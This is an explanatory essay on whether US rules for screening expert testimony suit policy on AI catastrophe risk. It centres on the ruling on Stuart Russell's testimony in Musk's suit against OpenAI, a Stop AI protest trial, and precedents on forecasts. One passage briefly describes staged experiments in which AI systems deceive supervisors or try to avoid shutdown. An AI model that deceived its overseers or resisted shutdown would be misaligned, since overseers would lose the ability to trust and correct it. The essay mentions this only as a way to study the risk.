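# Do courtroom standards of evidence suit policy decisions about future AI risk?

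## What does a court test before it lets an expert testify?

Expert testimony is evidence from a witness with specialized knowledge that jurors lack. In US federal courts, a judge screens this testimony before a jury hears it and excludes opinions that rest on unreliable methods. Legislatures and regulators also listen to experts, sometimes the same ones, without that screening. Both courts and policymakers now hear from experts who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death or human extinction. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, kept one such opinion from the jury in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Whether policymakers may also disregard opinions that courts exclude depends first on what judges are testing for.

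### From general acceptance to gatekeeping

For seventy years, American judges largely let scientists decide which methods an expert could rely on in court. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the technique lacked "general acceptance" in its field, and courts across the country adopted that test. After the US Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), general acceptance was no longer the only test in federal courts. The plaintiffs blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, for birth defects in their children. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier epidemiology, and the trial judge had excluded their testimony because scientists did not generally accept those methods as proof of cause.

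The Supreme Court replied that general acceptance could not be the only test, and that judges must examine the reasoning for themselves, a duty lawyers call gatekeeping. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that the majority was asking judges to become "amateur scientists", according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the manual that federal judges consult on science. When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges excluded the families' experts again, this time because the experts had done their research for the lawsuit, no one had peer reviewed it, and they had not explained how they reached their conclusions.

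### Rule 702, element by element

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test, and its current text took effect in December 2023. The side that offers the expert (the proponent) must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each of the rule's requirements (U.S. Code, *Rule 702*, 2023). The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Engilis v. Monsanto* that the law contains no presumption in favor of admission. That suit was over the weedkiller Roundup and a man's blood cancer. If the other side does not object to the testimony, the judge need not apply the test.

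A witness must first qualify as an expert by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Judges read this requirement generously. One court let an engineer with nearly three decades at Ford identify the make, model and year of a kidnapper's vehicle from surveillance video. At the workshop behind the National Academies' *Emerging Areas of Science, Engineering, and Medicine for the Courts* (2021), Judge Patti Saris said that experts are rarely excluded over their qualifications. Courts screen experts mainly through the four lettered requirements that follow.

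**(a) Help.** The expert's knowledge must help the jury to understand the evidence or to decide a fact in issue. The Supreme Court in *Daubert* spoke of "fit" between the opinion and the dispute. The threshold is low. In a prosecution over clinics that sold painkiller prescriptions, an appeals court approved a medical expert because he could explain how the clinics differed from ordinary ones, even though he could not call any particular prescription illegitimate. An expert may also testify only about general principles. The committee that drafts the rules gives thermodynamics and blood clotting as examples, and a computer scientist could presumably do the same for machine learning. But a true and important statement fails this requirement if it has no bearing on the issues in the lawsuit.

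**(b) Sufficient facts or data.** This requirement concerns quantity. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), a man with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, claimed that his father had carried asbestos fibers home from work on his clothes. Two experts agreed that this exposure had been a substantial cause of his cancer. Neither had any information about how much asbestos the father had been exposed to at work or the son at home, and the Ninth Circuit held that they had too few facts or data to support their opinions. The committee counts other experts' reliable opinions as data, and an expert may also reason from hypothetical facts if the evidence supports them.

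**(c) Reliable principles and methods.** Here the judge may draw on five considerations from *Daubert*:

1. whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has tested it;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards and controls govern its use;
5. how far the scientific community accepts it.

An expert doesn't have to satisfy a set number of items on this checklist. General acceptance, which used to be the whole test, is now the last item. Peer review helps an expert, but a court can still admit testimony without it. The Ninth Circuit has especially stressed this for rare diseases, which few people study.

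**(d) Reliable application.** The expert's opinion must reflect a reliable use of the methods on the facts of the case. Before 2023, the rule required that the expert had "reliably applied" the methods. The new wording also covers the stated conclusion, so a sound method is no longer enough to admit an overconfident claim. The committee was especially concerned with forensic science. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an account by the committee's reporter, includes a conversation in which Eric Lander, who co-chaired a White House advisory project on forensic evidence, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule to create an occasion for issuing guidance. In its note to the eventual amendment, the committee advised forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty where their methods are subjective.

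Two later Supreme Court cases added to this test. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Court upheld the exclusion of experts who blamed a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. It found an "analytical gap" between their data and their conclusion, since one of the studies they relied on, for example, concerned infant mice with a different cancer. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), which involved an analyst of tire failures, the Court extended gatekeeping from scientists to all experts and gave judges wide latitude over which of the five considerations to use.

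The 2023 amendment also corrected many judges' practice of leaving doubts about an expert's data or reasoning to the jury as questions of weight, meaning how much the evidence proves. The committee called this a misapplication of the rule. The judge must find that the expert has a sufficient basis and has applied the methods reliably before leaving any remaining criticisms to the jury.

Still, a judge can admit expert testimony without deciding whether it is correct. The committee describes the reliability requirement as lower than the "merits standard of correctness", and two experts who contradict each other can both pass. At the National Academies' workshop, Judge Thomas Schroeder compared the judge to the editor of a scientific journal, who decides whether a manuscript meets the standards of the field, even if he disagrees with its conclusion. The committee's 2000 review of the cases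 found that excluding expert testimony was the exception.

### Admissible, sufficient, proved

Courts separate three questions about evidence that people often confuse. *Admissibility* is whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence. *Sufficiency* is whether all the admitted evidence, read in favor of the side that must prove its claim, would allow a reasonable jury to find for that side. The *standard of proof* is how sure the jury must be to find for that side. The judge decides admissibility and sufficiency, and the jury, if there is one, decides whether the standard of proof is met.

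American courts usually apply one of three standards of proof. The lowest, preponderance of the evidence, requires that a claim be more likely true than not, and it applies in most civil suits. Some grave civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, require clear and convincing evidence, which is a stricter standard. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the strictest of the three. One side also has the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove its claim. If the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced, that side loses.

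An invented case illustrates the three decisions. Ana Brandt cleaned machine parts with a solvent for nine years, then developed leukemia. She sues the solvent's maker and has to prove both general causation (the solvent can cause leukemia) and specific causation (it caused hers). Her epidemiologist has studies in which leukemia was three times as common as usual among heavily exposed factory workers, but Brandt's exposure was much lighter. Judge Sarah Vance told the National Academies' workshop about a similar real dispute, in which an expert extrapolated from high doses of benzene to the small amounts in gasoline. She considers cases that involve such extrapolation the hardest.

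The maker objects to the epidemiologist, and the judge turns to Rule 702. Nobody disputes her qualifications, and her evidence would plainly help. But if she has neither measurements nor a sound estimate of how much solvent Brandt breathed, she is in the same position as the experts in *Stephens*. If the factory kept air readings, the argument moves to whether she can infer the effects of light exposure from those of heavy exposure. If she merely asserts that a smaller dose must also be dangerous, she leaves a gap like the one in *Joiner*. If she uses a dose-response model that other epidemiologists use and states its margin of error, her testimony has a fair chance of being admitted, even if the judge privately finds the maker's expert more convincing.

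If the judge excludes her, the case probably ends there, because Brandt has no other evidence of cause. In *Engilis*, the court excluded the expert's opinion because he had not reliably ruled out obesity as a cause of the plaintiff's cancer. That opinion was the only evidence of causation, so the court gave judgment to Monsanto without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result for the same reason in *Jensen v. Camco Manufacturing, LLC*. In such cases, the court decides only that one plaintiff failed to prove the claim and makes no finding that the product is safe.

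Suppose instead that the epidemiologist's method is reliable and the judge admits her testimony. Her model estimates that leukemia develops in 60 of every 10,000 people who never touched the solvent and in 72 of every 10,000 with Brandt's level of exposure. If the solvent adds cases and does not merely hasten those that would have come anyway, it caused 12 of the 72, so the chance that it caused Brandt's is one in six. On that figure alone, no reasonable jury could find it more likely than not that the solvent made Brandt ill. The judge can therefore end the case before trial for insufficient evidence, even though the epidemiologist's testimony is admissible.

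For a regulator setting an exposure limit, the same 12 extra cases per 10,000 amount to 1,200 people across a million workers, and the regulator does not need to know who they are.

If Brandt's exposure had instead matched that of the workers in the studies, the count among people like her would rise from 60 to 180. The solvent would account for 120 of the 180, so the chance that it caused her illness would rise to two in three. Courts differ over how strictly to apply this arithmetic, but her case should reach a jury. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 104*, the maker can still attack the weight or credibility of evidence the judge has admitted. It can cross-examine her expert and call its own, and the jury decides whether to believe Brandt's expert. If prosecutors charged the maker's directors with a crime over the same illness, the epidemiologist's testimony would have to meet the same Rule 702,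 but a two-in-three chance would fall far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

In Brandt's case, the judge and the jury applied "more likely than not" to different questions. The judge decided whether the expert's method met that standard for reliability, and the jury decided whether the solvent met it as the cause of the disease. Neither use of the standard prevents an expert from testifying to a small probability. An engineer who reliably estimates a 2 percent yearly chance that a dam will fail can satisfy Rule 702 if a chance of that size matters to the case.

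### Facts about the parties and facts about the world

Brandt's exposure is a fact about one person, while a regulator's exposure limit rests on facts about everyone who handles the solvent. Proctor (2024) notes that lawyers faced the difficulty of proving such general facts well before they had a name for them. Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, named them "legislative facts" in a 1942 *Harvard Law Review* article. The drafting committee adopted his terms in its notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 201*, which deals with facts that a court may accept without proof. Adjudicative facts concern the parties: "who did what, where, when, how, and with what motive or intent". Legislative facts bear on legal reasoning and lawmaking, whether by a court shaping a legal principle or a legislature passing a statute.

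Davis thought trial procedure suits adjudicative facts because the parties know what they did, each has a stake in the answer, and fairness requires that each have the chance to meet the other's evidence with rebuttal, cross-examination and argument. Neither side has that kind of special knowledge about general facts about the world. Davis also observed that the general facts that matter most for hard policy questions are seldom beyond dispute, and he argued that judge-made law would stop growing if judges could think only about indisputable facts.

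The committee's example is *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), in which the Supreme Court kept an old rule that barred one spouse from testifying against the other because it thought such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. The Court relied on this debatable factual claim without the certainty that Rule 201 demands for adjudicative facts. The committee saw nothing improper in this. For legislative facts, it endorsed the view that a judge may search for data independently and may consult the parties' sources or ignore them. A court can still choose to take evidence on such facts. In 1934, the Supreme Court sent a dispute over New York's milk controls back for evidence on the economics of the trade.

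So even judges work under looser rules when they reason about the world in general. Rule 101 limits the federal rules of evidence to proceedings in United States courts, so they do not bind legislatures, or agencies engaged in rulemaking, which means writing general rules for the future. A congressional committee has no jury to protect and no defendant whose past conduct it must judge. It may hear a witness whom a trial judge would exclude, and give the testimony whatever weight it likes. Agencies have less freedom, because statutes fix what they must show and courts review their reasons, but those constraints come from other parts of the law. When an agency decides a dispute about one company's conduct, it is finding adjudicative facts, and its procedure becomes more like a trial.

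The distinction is less tidy than Davis's labels suggest, because a proposition's category depends on how it is used. Whether a solvent can cause leukemia is a general fact about chemistry and the body. In Brandt's suit, the jury decides that question and her expert must satisfy Rule 702. When the same question comes up in setting an exposure limit, it is one of legislative fact. Likewise, "Advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people" can be part of one party's case against another or a reason for a statute.

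### What experts on AI catastrophe offer

Testimony of this kind draws on four sorts of material, and they would fare differently under Rule 702.

The first is an argument about mechanism, which explains how ordinary development could lead to disaster. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, outlined one as the expert in Musk's suit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California listed four opinions from his report: (1) AI is a powerful and transformative technology; (2) without further progress in understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society; (3) companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that match people across most intellectual work) despite those risks; and (4) the risks could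 become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately. A judge can check some of these claims against data, but the last concerns something that has not happened. For the claim about incentives, for example, Russell pointed to the scale of private investment.

A second sort of evidence comes from experiments on models. Researchers place an AI system in a staged situation and record what it does, such as whether it deceives its supervisors or tries to avoid a shutdown. Other laboratories can repeat the test and count the results, which fits the *Daubert* considerations well. The weak point is inferring from a staged test of today's system how a more capable one would behave in the world. Brandt's epidemiologist faced a similar problem in inferring the effects of light doses from those of heavy ones.

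Incidents are events in which an AI system in use caused harm or nearly did. Records and witnesses can establish them like any other past event. An expert who cites them as signs of a coming catastrophe still has to justify predicting a much larger harm from smaller ones.

Another sort of material is an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, either from one researcher or executive or as the median of many estimates in a survey. The people who give these estimates often don't testify themselves. Local News Matters reports that at the pretrial hearing in Musk's suit, his lawyers cited estimates from industry leaders to support Russell's view that the risk exists. Of the four sorts of material, this one fits the *Daubert* list worst. An estimate may summarize a great deal of thought, but its error rate can't be measured, because there are no earlier human extinctions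 against which to score the forecasters.

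## What happened when AI catastrophe testimony was offered in court?

Elon Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board three years later. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, claiming that they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a for-profit business. The jury had to decide what the founders had promised and whether they had kept those promises. Neither side had to prove that AI is dangerous, but Musk cited the danger to explain why he had wanted a charity. He told the jury that he had feared AI would be a "double-edged sword" and had wanted a counterweight to Google, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). His lawyers called Stuart Russell to testify about the technology and its risks.

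### The order on Russell's four opinions

Before the trial, OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell's testimony under Rule 702 and Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweigh its value. OpenAI's lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in the same dispute, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This was awkward for OpenAI but of little use to Musk under the rules of evidence, because Altman's signature shows what he was willing to endorse without providing a method for estimating the risk.

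At a hearing on March 13, 2026, the judge said she would probably let Russell testify. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her at least to stop Russell from telling jurors that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could threaten humanity's existence, Local News Matters reports. The lawyer said that Russell put this risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years without a scientific basis, and that jurors who heard the figure might start to worry about themselves and their families. The judge agreed to reconsider the point, and twelve days later she ruled on each of Russell's opinions.

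| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Could he give it to the jury? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant, since he offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices; unfairly prejudicial | Yes |
| Without progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks | The same | Yes |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | The same, and based only on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article | Yes |
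| The risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addresses them | The same, and "speculative and unreliable", with extinction probabilities he had not analyzed himself | No |

In her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified on all of these subjects. She thought general evidence about AI's power and risks could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit, even if the witness had no opinion on how OpenAI handles safety. She also saw no unfair prejudice in this evidence, since Musk had started his own for-profit AI company. She accepted Russell's experience in the field and his evidence of massive private investment as a basis for his opinion on incentives, citing an earlier case in which forty years of work in an industry had given an expert a sufficient basis for his opinion.

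The judge gave one paragraph of reasons for excluding the fourth opinion, all concerning the extinction probabilities that Russell cited. Musk's side had confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt these probabilities as his own opinion. They were therefore hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements that a party offers as true. An expert may draw on other people's work to reach a conclusion, but may not be a mere "conduit" for what they said, because the other side cannot cross-examine people who are not there. The judge also relied on Rule 403, finding that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the value of the fourth opinion "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

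The judge excluded all of Russell's fourth opinion, although her stated reason was narrower. His own summary of the opinion contains no number, so under her reasoning he could perhaps have dropped the borrowed figures and kept the rest. She did not say whether she agreed with OpenAI that the opinion was speculative and unreliable, and she did not apply the five *Daubert* considerations to it. The order therefore leaves open whether the argument for AI catastrophe would pass Rule 702 on its own.

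### Whose number was it?

OpenAI's lawyer attributed a yearly risk of 1 to 3 percent to Russell, but according to the order, Russell adopted none of the cited probabilities. His deposition (sworn questioning before trial) on December 2, 2025 may explain the confusion. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, someone asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. Russell called this "the right question". When pressed, he said it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". He could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from. He took the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25 percent to be a best guess, and thought the numbers from leading researchers and the heads of AI companies were all in that range.

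A risk of 1 to 3 percent a year comes to roughly 10 to 26 percent over ten years. The lawyer's figure may be the same borrowed estimates accumulated over a decade, but neither the order nor the press account of the hearing confirms this.

Russell also used the estimates in an argument that doesn't require them to be accurate. He argued that humanity would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and that nothing the executives and researchers had said gave any reason to believe the real risk was close to that. A risk of 1 percent a year would be a million times higher. On this argument, AI developers have to show that the risk is tiny, and uncertainty counts against them. In court, the burden of proof fell on Musk's lawyers instead, and they could hardly meet it with figures whose origin their own expert could not explain.

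Gonzalez Rogers was more lenient with another contested number, an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions. The defendants' lawyers called his method "made up" and his results "unverifiable". The judge said at the March hearing that she found his report "not particularly persuasive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. She still admitted it, because admissibility did not depend on whether she agreed with it.

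Wazzan had based his estimate on Musk's share of the early funding, the stake in OpenAI that its founders had proposed for Musk in 2017, Musk's stake in his own company xAI, and the help Musk gave besides money. The judge did not consider it a serious problem that Wazzan followed no accepted method, because the case was unusual and startups are hard to value. She treated the complaint that he had cherry-picked his factors as a question of the testimony's weight rather than its admissibility. This is close to the habit that the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to correct, although she first found that he had adequately explained and supported his estimate.

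The court allowed Wazzan's testimony despite its novelty and the judge's private doubts. Wazzan gave his own figure and explained how he had reached it, so the defendants could question him about every step. Russell had cited other people's figures. An expert who built his own estimate of AI risk from stated premises would be in a stronger position than Russell was, but he would still have to deal with Rule 403, since a probability of extinction is much more likely to frighten a juror than a company valuation is.

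### What the jury heard

The jury heard about extinction from Musk anyway. According to Fortune (2026), he told the nine jurors on April 28, his first day on the stand, that AI "could kill us all", and cited *The Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one. Musk was a party to the case, and a party may testify about what he feared and why he acted on it. Jurors could treat his words as evidence of his motives without taking them as evidence that he was right, although it is hard to know whether they made that distinction.

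Two days later, before the jurors came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that Russell should be free to discuss such risks too. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange. Molo said it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury, and that "we all could die because of AI". Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible". She also found it ironic that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite those risks. "There are risks, sure," she said, but she told Molo, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold that trial one day.

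NTD reports that the judge barred Russell from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios at all, which goes well beyond her written order's exclusion of borrowed probabilities. Her emphasis had also changed. In March she had held that AI's potential risks were directly related to Musk's theory of the case, and had objected to unsupported numbers. By the end of April she was mainly worried that the trial would be sidetracked. Rule 403 covers both concerns, but a worry about distraction has little to do with how good the evidence for catastrophe is. Her remark about "credible" risks could mean that she had judged the extinction scenarios and found them not credible. But one phrase from an oral argument is weak evidence of that, especially as NTD gets her name wrong and she made no such finding in writing.

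Russell had reason to be careful on the stand because the judge could strike a witness's entire testimony for failing to comply with her rulings, under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026). He testified on May 4 as Musk's only expert on AI technology, at a rate of $5,000 an hour. ABC News reports that he described racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. He also discussed cybersecurity threats and misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. He told the jury there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026), and that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage.

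Accounts differ slightly on how close he came to the forbidden subject. *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI*, on the Italian site Punto Informatico, reports that he could not speak about threats to human existence. ABC News reports that he said the "winner take all" struggle over AI is threatening humanity, though only the three quoted words are certainly his. If the paraphrase is accurate, the jury did hear some of the fourth opinion.

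On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that Russell was not assessing the company's corporate structure or its specific safety policies. The judge had refused in March to exclude him on that ground, but in May OpenAI could still use these limits to persuade jurors that his testimony did not matter much.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, outside a three-year statute of limitations. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for aiding OpenAI. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. Russell's missing opinion could hardly have changed this outcome, because the danger of AI has no bearing on when Musk's time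 to sue ran out. For the same reason, the verdict is not evidence that jurors rejected warnings about AI.

### A blockade and the necessity defense

A criminal trial in San Francisco came closer to addressing the danger itself. On February 22, 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused. Prosecutors charged one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, with misdemeanors including trespassing and interfering with a business.

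Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Mishaan had also subpoenaed Altman, whom Kaufmyn quoted as saying that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". The subpoena failed in December, and Kaufmyn hoped to have it reissued. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), it was still uncertain as the trial opened whether the judge would allow the necessity defense. Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last about ten days with that defense and less without it.

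In Musk's case, AI risk helped to explain why people had made certain promises. In a necessity defense, the risk would have been part of what the defendant had to prove. California's standard jury instruction requires her to show, among other things, that it is more likely than not that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that a reasonable person would also have thought her act necessary. An expert on AI could help show that her fear was reasonable. He would have more trouble showing that a catastrophe of unknown date was an emergency, and he could do little to show that she had no legal alternative when she could have protested on the sidewalk a few feet away.

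Such an expert would also have faced different rules, because California courts do not use the *Daubert* test. They still apply the *Frye* test of general acceptance to new scientific techniques. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's supreme court also told trial judges to exclude speculative expert opinion of any kind. That rule would probably matter more, since an argument about how AI might escape human control may not count as a "technique".

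A jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts listed in the San Francisco District Attorney's announcement, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, and Local News Matters reported the verdict on June 10, 2026. The announcement does not mention a necessity defense or an AI expert, so it is unclear whether the judge allowed either. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". Her statement could fit a jury that considered and rejected a necessity defense, but a prosecutor could say the same after any protester's conviction. David Krueger, an AI researcher, had told a press conference on the steps of City Hall that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", but the announcement does not mention any expert making that point under oath.

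### How far the rulings reach

The Russell ruling is therefore the clearer of the two, but it is narrow. It is one trial judge's decision about one expert's report, and it does not bind other courts. An expert who gives a jury estimates of the chance of human extinction without adopting them can expect the other side to cite it. The ruling does not settle how a court would treat an expert who defended his own estimate, or who gave no number and explained how a catastrophe could happen, in a lawsuit where one side had to prove the danger. Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that such a lawsuit may come. Any expert who gives a probability in it will probably have to answer the question from Russell's deposition of whether there is a scientifically reliable way to reach one.

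## Why do courts screen experts, and do they only look back?

The trial on AI safety that Gonzalez Rogers imagined would be about the future, but the Supreme Court justified screening experts partly by the needs of disputes about the past. At the end of its opinion in *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) reasoned that scientists can consider many wrong hypotheses because they eventually find the errors and learn from them, while a court has to resolve disputes "finally and quickly". Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the Court that conjectures that are probably wrong are of little use in reaching a binding judgment "about a particular set of events in the past".

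Blackmun was also concerned about jurors. He quoted another judge's warning that expert evidence can be "both powerful and quite misleading" because it is so hard to evaluate. But he thought the drug company was too pessimistic in predicting that "befuddled juries" would fall for pseudoscience if general acceptance stopped being the test. Jurors would still have the help of cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions from the judge.

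Another reason to screen experts, though Blackmun said little about it, is that each side looks for experts who support its case and calls only those. If 95 of 100 specialists agree, the jury may still hear one from each camp and conclude that the field is evenly split. Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, quotes an 1872 law journal that compared opposing experts to colliding rays of light, which end "only in utter darkness".

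Blackmun admitted that any gatekeeping, however flexible, will sometimes keep the jury from learning of "authentic insights and innovations". He accepted this because the rules of evidence exist to settle particular disputes, not to reach "cosmic understanding". The harm is tolerable in an ordinary lawsuit. One litigant may lose a case that she deserved to win, but the scientist can continue the research, and other people can still act on it. The harm would be much greater if the insight were a warning about a danger to everyone and no other institution took it up after the court had excluded it.

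### Which reasons apply outside the courtroom?

Most legislators know no more science than jurors do, so a misleading expert can fool them too. But a juror has to decide on what the lawyers presented, while a legislative committee can call more witnesses, have its staff read the literature, commission a study and return to the subject the next year. Agencies are even less like juries, since they employ scientists and can convene panels of outside ones.

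Interested parties select evidence in policymaking too. Lobbyists choose which studies to bring to a legislator, and committee leaders choose who testifies. But the legislator can look for other evidence, and an agency that invites public comment on a proposed rule may receive evidence that no litigant would have paid for.

A legislature has much less need for a quick and final judgment than a court does. The judge in Ana Brandt's suit over the solvent can't tell her to come back when the epidemiology is better. A legislature can pass a temporary measure, require companies to report what they know, and amend the law as evidence comes in. This makes it safer to act on weak evidence, but also easier to put off acting. Being able to revise the law helps only with mistakes that can be corrected afterwards. If a legislature leaves alone a danger that turns out to be real and very large, amending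 the statute will not help.

Blackmun's last reason, that courts deal with past events, doesn't seem to apply to policy. But courts often consider future events too.

### Mergers and dangerous prisoners

Even Brandt's lawsuit would involve some prediction. If she won, the jury would have to estimate her future medical bills and the wages she would never earn, with the help of doctors and economists.

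Courts decide merger cases by predicting the effect on competition. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring another where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the government usually sues before the companies combine. In *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States* (1962), the Supreme Court read "may" to mean that Congress was concerned with probabilities rather than certainties. When the government tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, its economist, Carl Shapiro, used a model of bargaining between television companies to predict higher prices. Judge Richard Leon, who heard the case without a jury, listened to the full forecast and watched the companies' lawyers expose its weaknesses. In 2018 he decided that the evidence did not support the numbers Shapiro had put into the model, and he let the merger go ahead.

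Courts have accepted much weaker forecasts even when a man's life depended on them. In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before he could be sentenced to death, the jurors had to find beyond a reasonable doubt that there was "a probability" that he would commit further violent crimes and remain a threat to society. Two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, testified that he would probably be violent again. Neither had examined him. They answered hypothetical questions describing his record, which included four earlier convictions, all for nonviolent drug or firearms offenses. Grigson put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute", and the jury reached its decision in an hour.

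In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association sided with Barefoot before the U.S. Supreme Court. Its best estimate was that two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence are wrong. The majority did not dispute the figure. Justice Byron White wrote that excluding all such testimony would be like trying to "disinvent the wheel", because judges and parole boards have to predict behavior whenever they decide on bail, sentences and release. He noted that the association did not claim psychiatrists were always wrong about dangerousness, "only most of the time". He trusted the adversary process to sort good predictions from bad ones, although Barefoot's lawyers had called no expert of their own at the sentencing hearing.

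Blackmun, who would write *Daubert* ten years later, dissented. He argued that psychiatrists had no special skill at this task and that a layman with the right statistics could do at least as well, but that jurors would still defer to a doctor. He might have accepted such testimony in "a routine lawsuit for money damages", but he wanted greater reliability when a life was at stake.

*Barefoot* is weaker authority for admitting forecasts than it looks. The majority decided only that the Constitution did not forbid the testimony, and White treated what the federal rules of evidence allow as a separate question. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls *Barefoot* the Court's most roundly criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history. Texas judges have also become stricter since then. In *Coble v. State* (2010), the state's highest criminal court held that a trial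 judge should have excluded a psychiatrist's prediction of dangerousness because the prosecution had not shown that his method was reliable, although it upheld the death sentence.

Still, the case helps to explain when courts tolerate poor forecasts. Texas law made dangerousness the issue, so the jury had to decide it. In an opinion that White discussed, the California Supreme Court had observed that where a statute requires a finding of dangerousness, an expert prediction, "unreliable though it may be", is often the only evidence available. The judge in Musk's trial, by contrast, could decide the case without addressing AI catastrophe.

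The psychiatrists also had a track record, though it was poor. Researchers had followed people whom psychiatrists considered dangerous and counted how many became violent. An economist can likewise compare a model's predictions with prices after earlier mergers. Forecasts of human extinction have no such record, so a lawyer would find it harder to show a jury that the forecaster is overconfident.

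### Injunctions against feared harm

An injunction is a court order to do or not do something. Judges normally decide on injunctions without a jury, so one of the main reasons for screening experts is absent, and they may relax the rules of evidence at an early hearing. Some injunctions against future harm are routine. Courts order violent partners to stay away, and they can stop an employee from taking a job in which he might reveal his old employer's secrets.

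Outside such settings, Johnson found few cases in which courts had stopped an activity merely because it was too dangerous. A lawsuit after an accident is about who was at fault for an injury that has already happened. Before an accident, it is uncertain whether anyone will be hurt, since a man can drive carelessly all day and hit nobody. People who fear an accident also usually have somewhere else to turn. If a drunken neighbor fires guns in his front yard, calling the police is quicker than asking for an injunction.

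The strongest precedent Johnson found is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A coal company in the Kentucky mountains was removing the pillars of coal that supported its mine, and a railroad feared that the ground would slide onto its tracks. The experts who testified were evenly split on whether the danger was real. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide could kill passengers only if it fell just as a train was passing, which he thought too unlikely to count as a probability. The appeals court agreed that the odds were against a disaster but reversed him, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

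Courts do not take that sentence literally. If they did, they could stop almost anything. How probable a harm must be, given its size, is a separate question. The facts in Kentucky were also easier to grasp than the sentence suggests, because the judges were considering a particular mine above a particular railroad, and everyone knew that mountainsides can slide.

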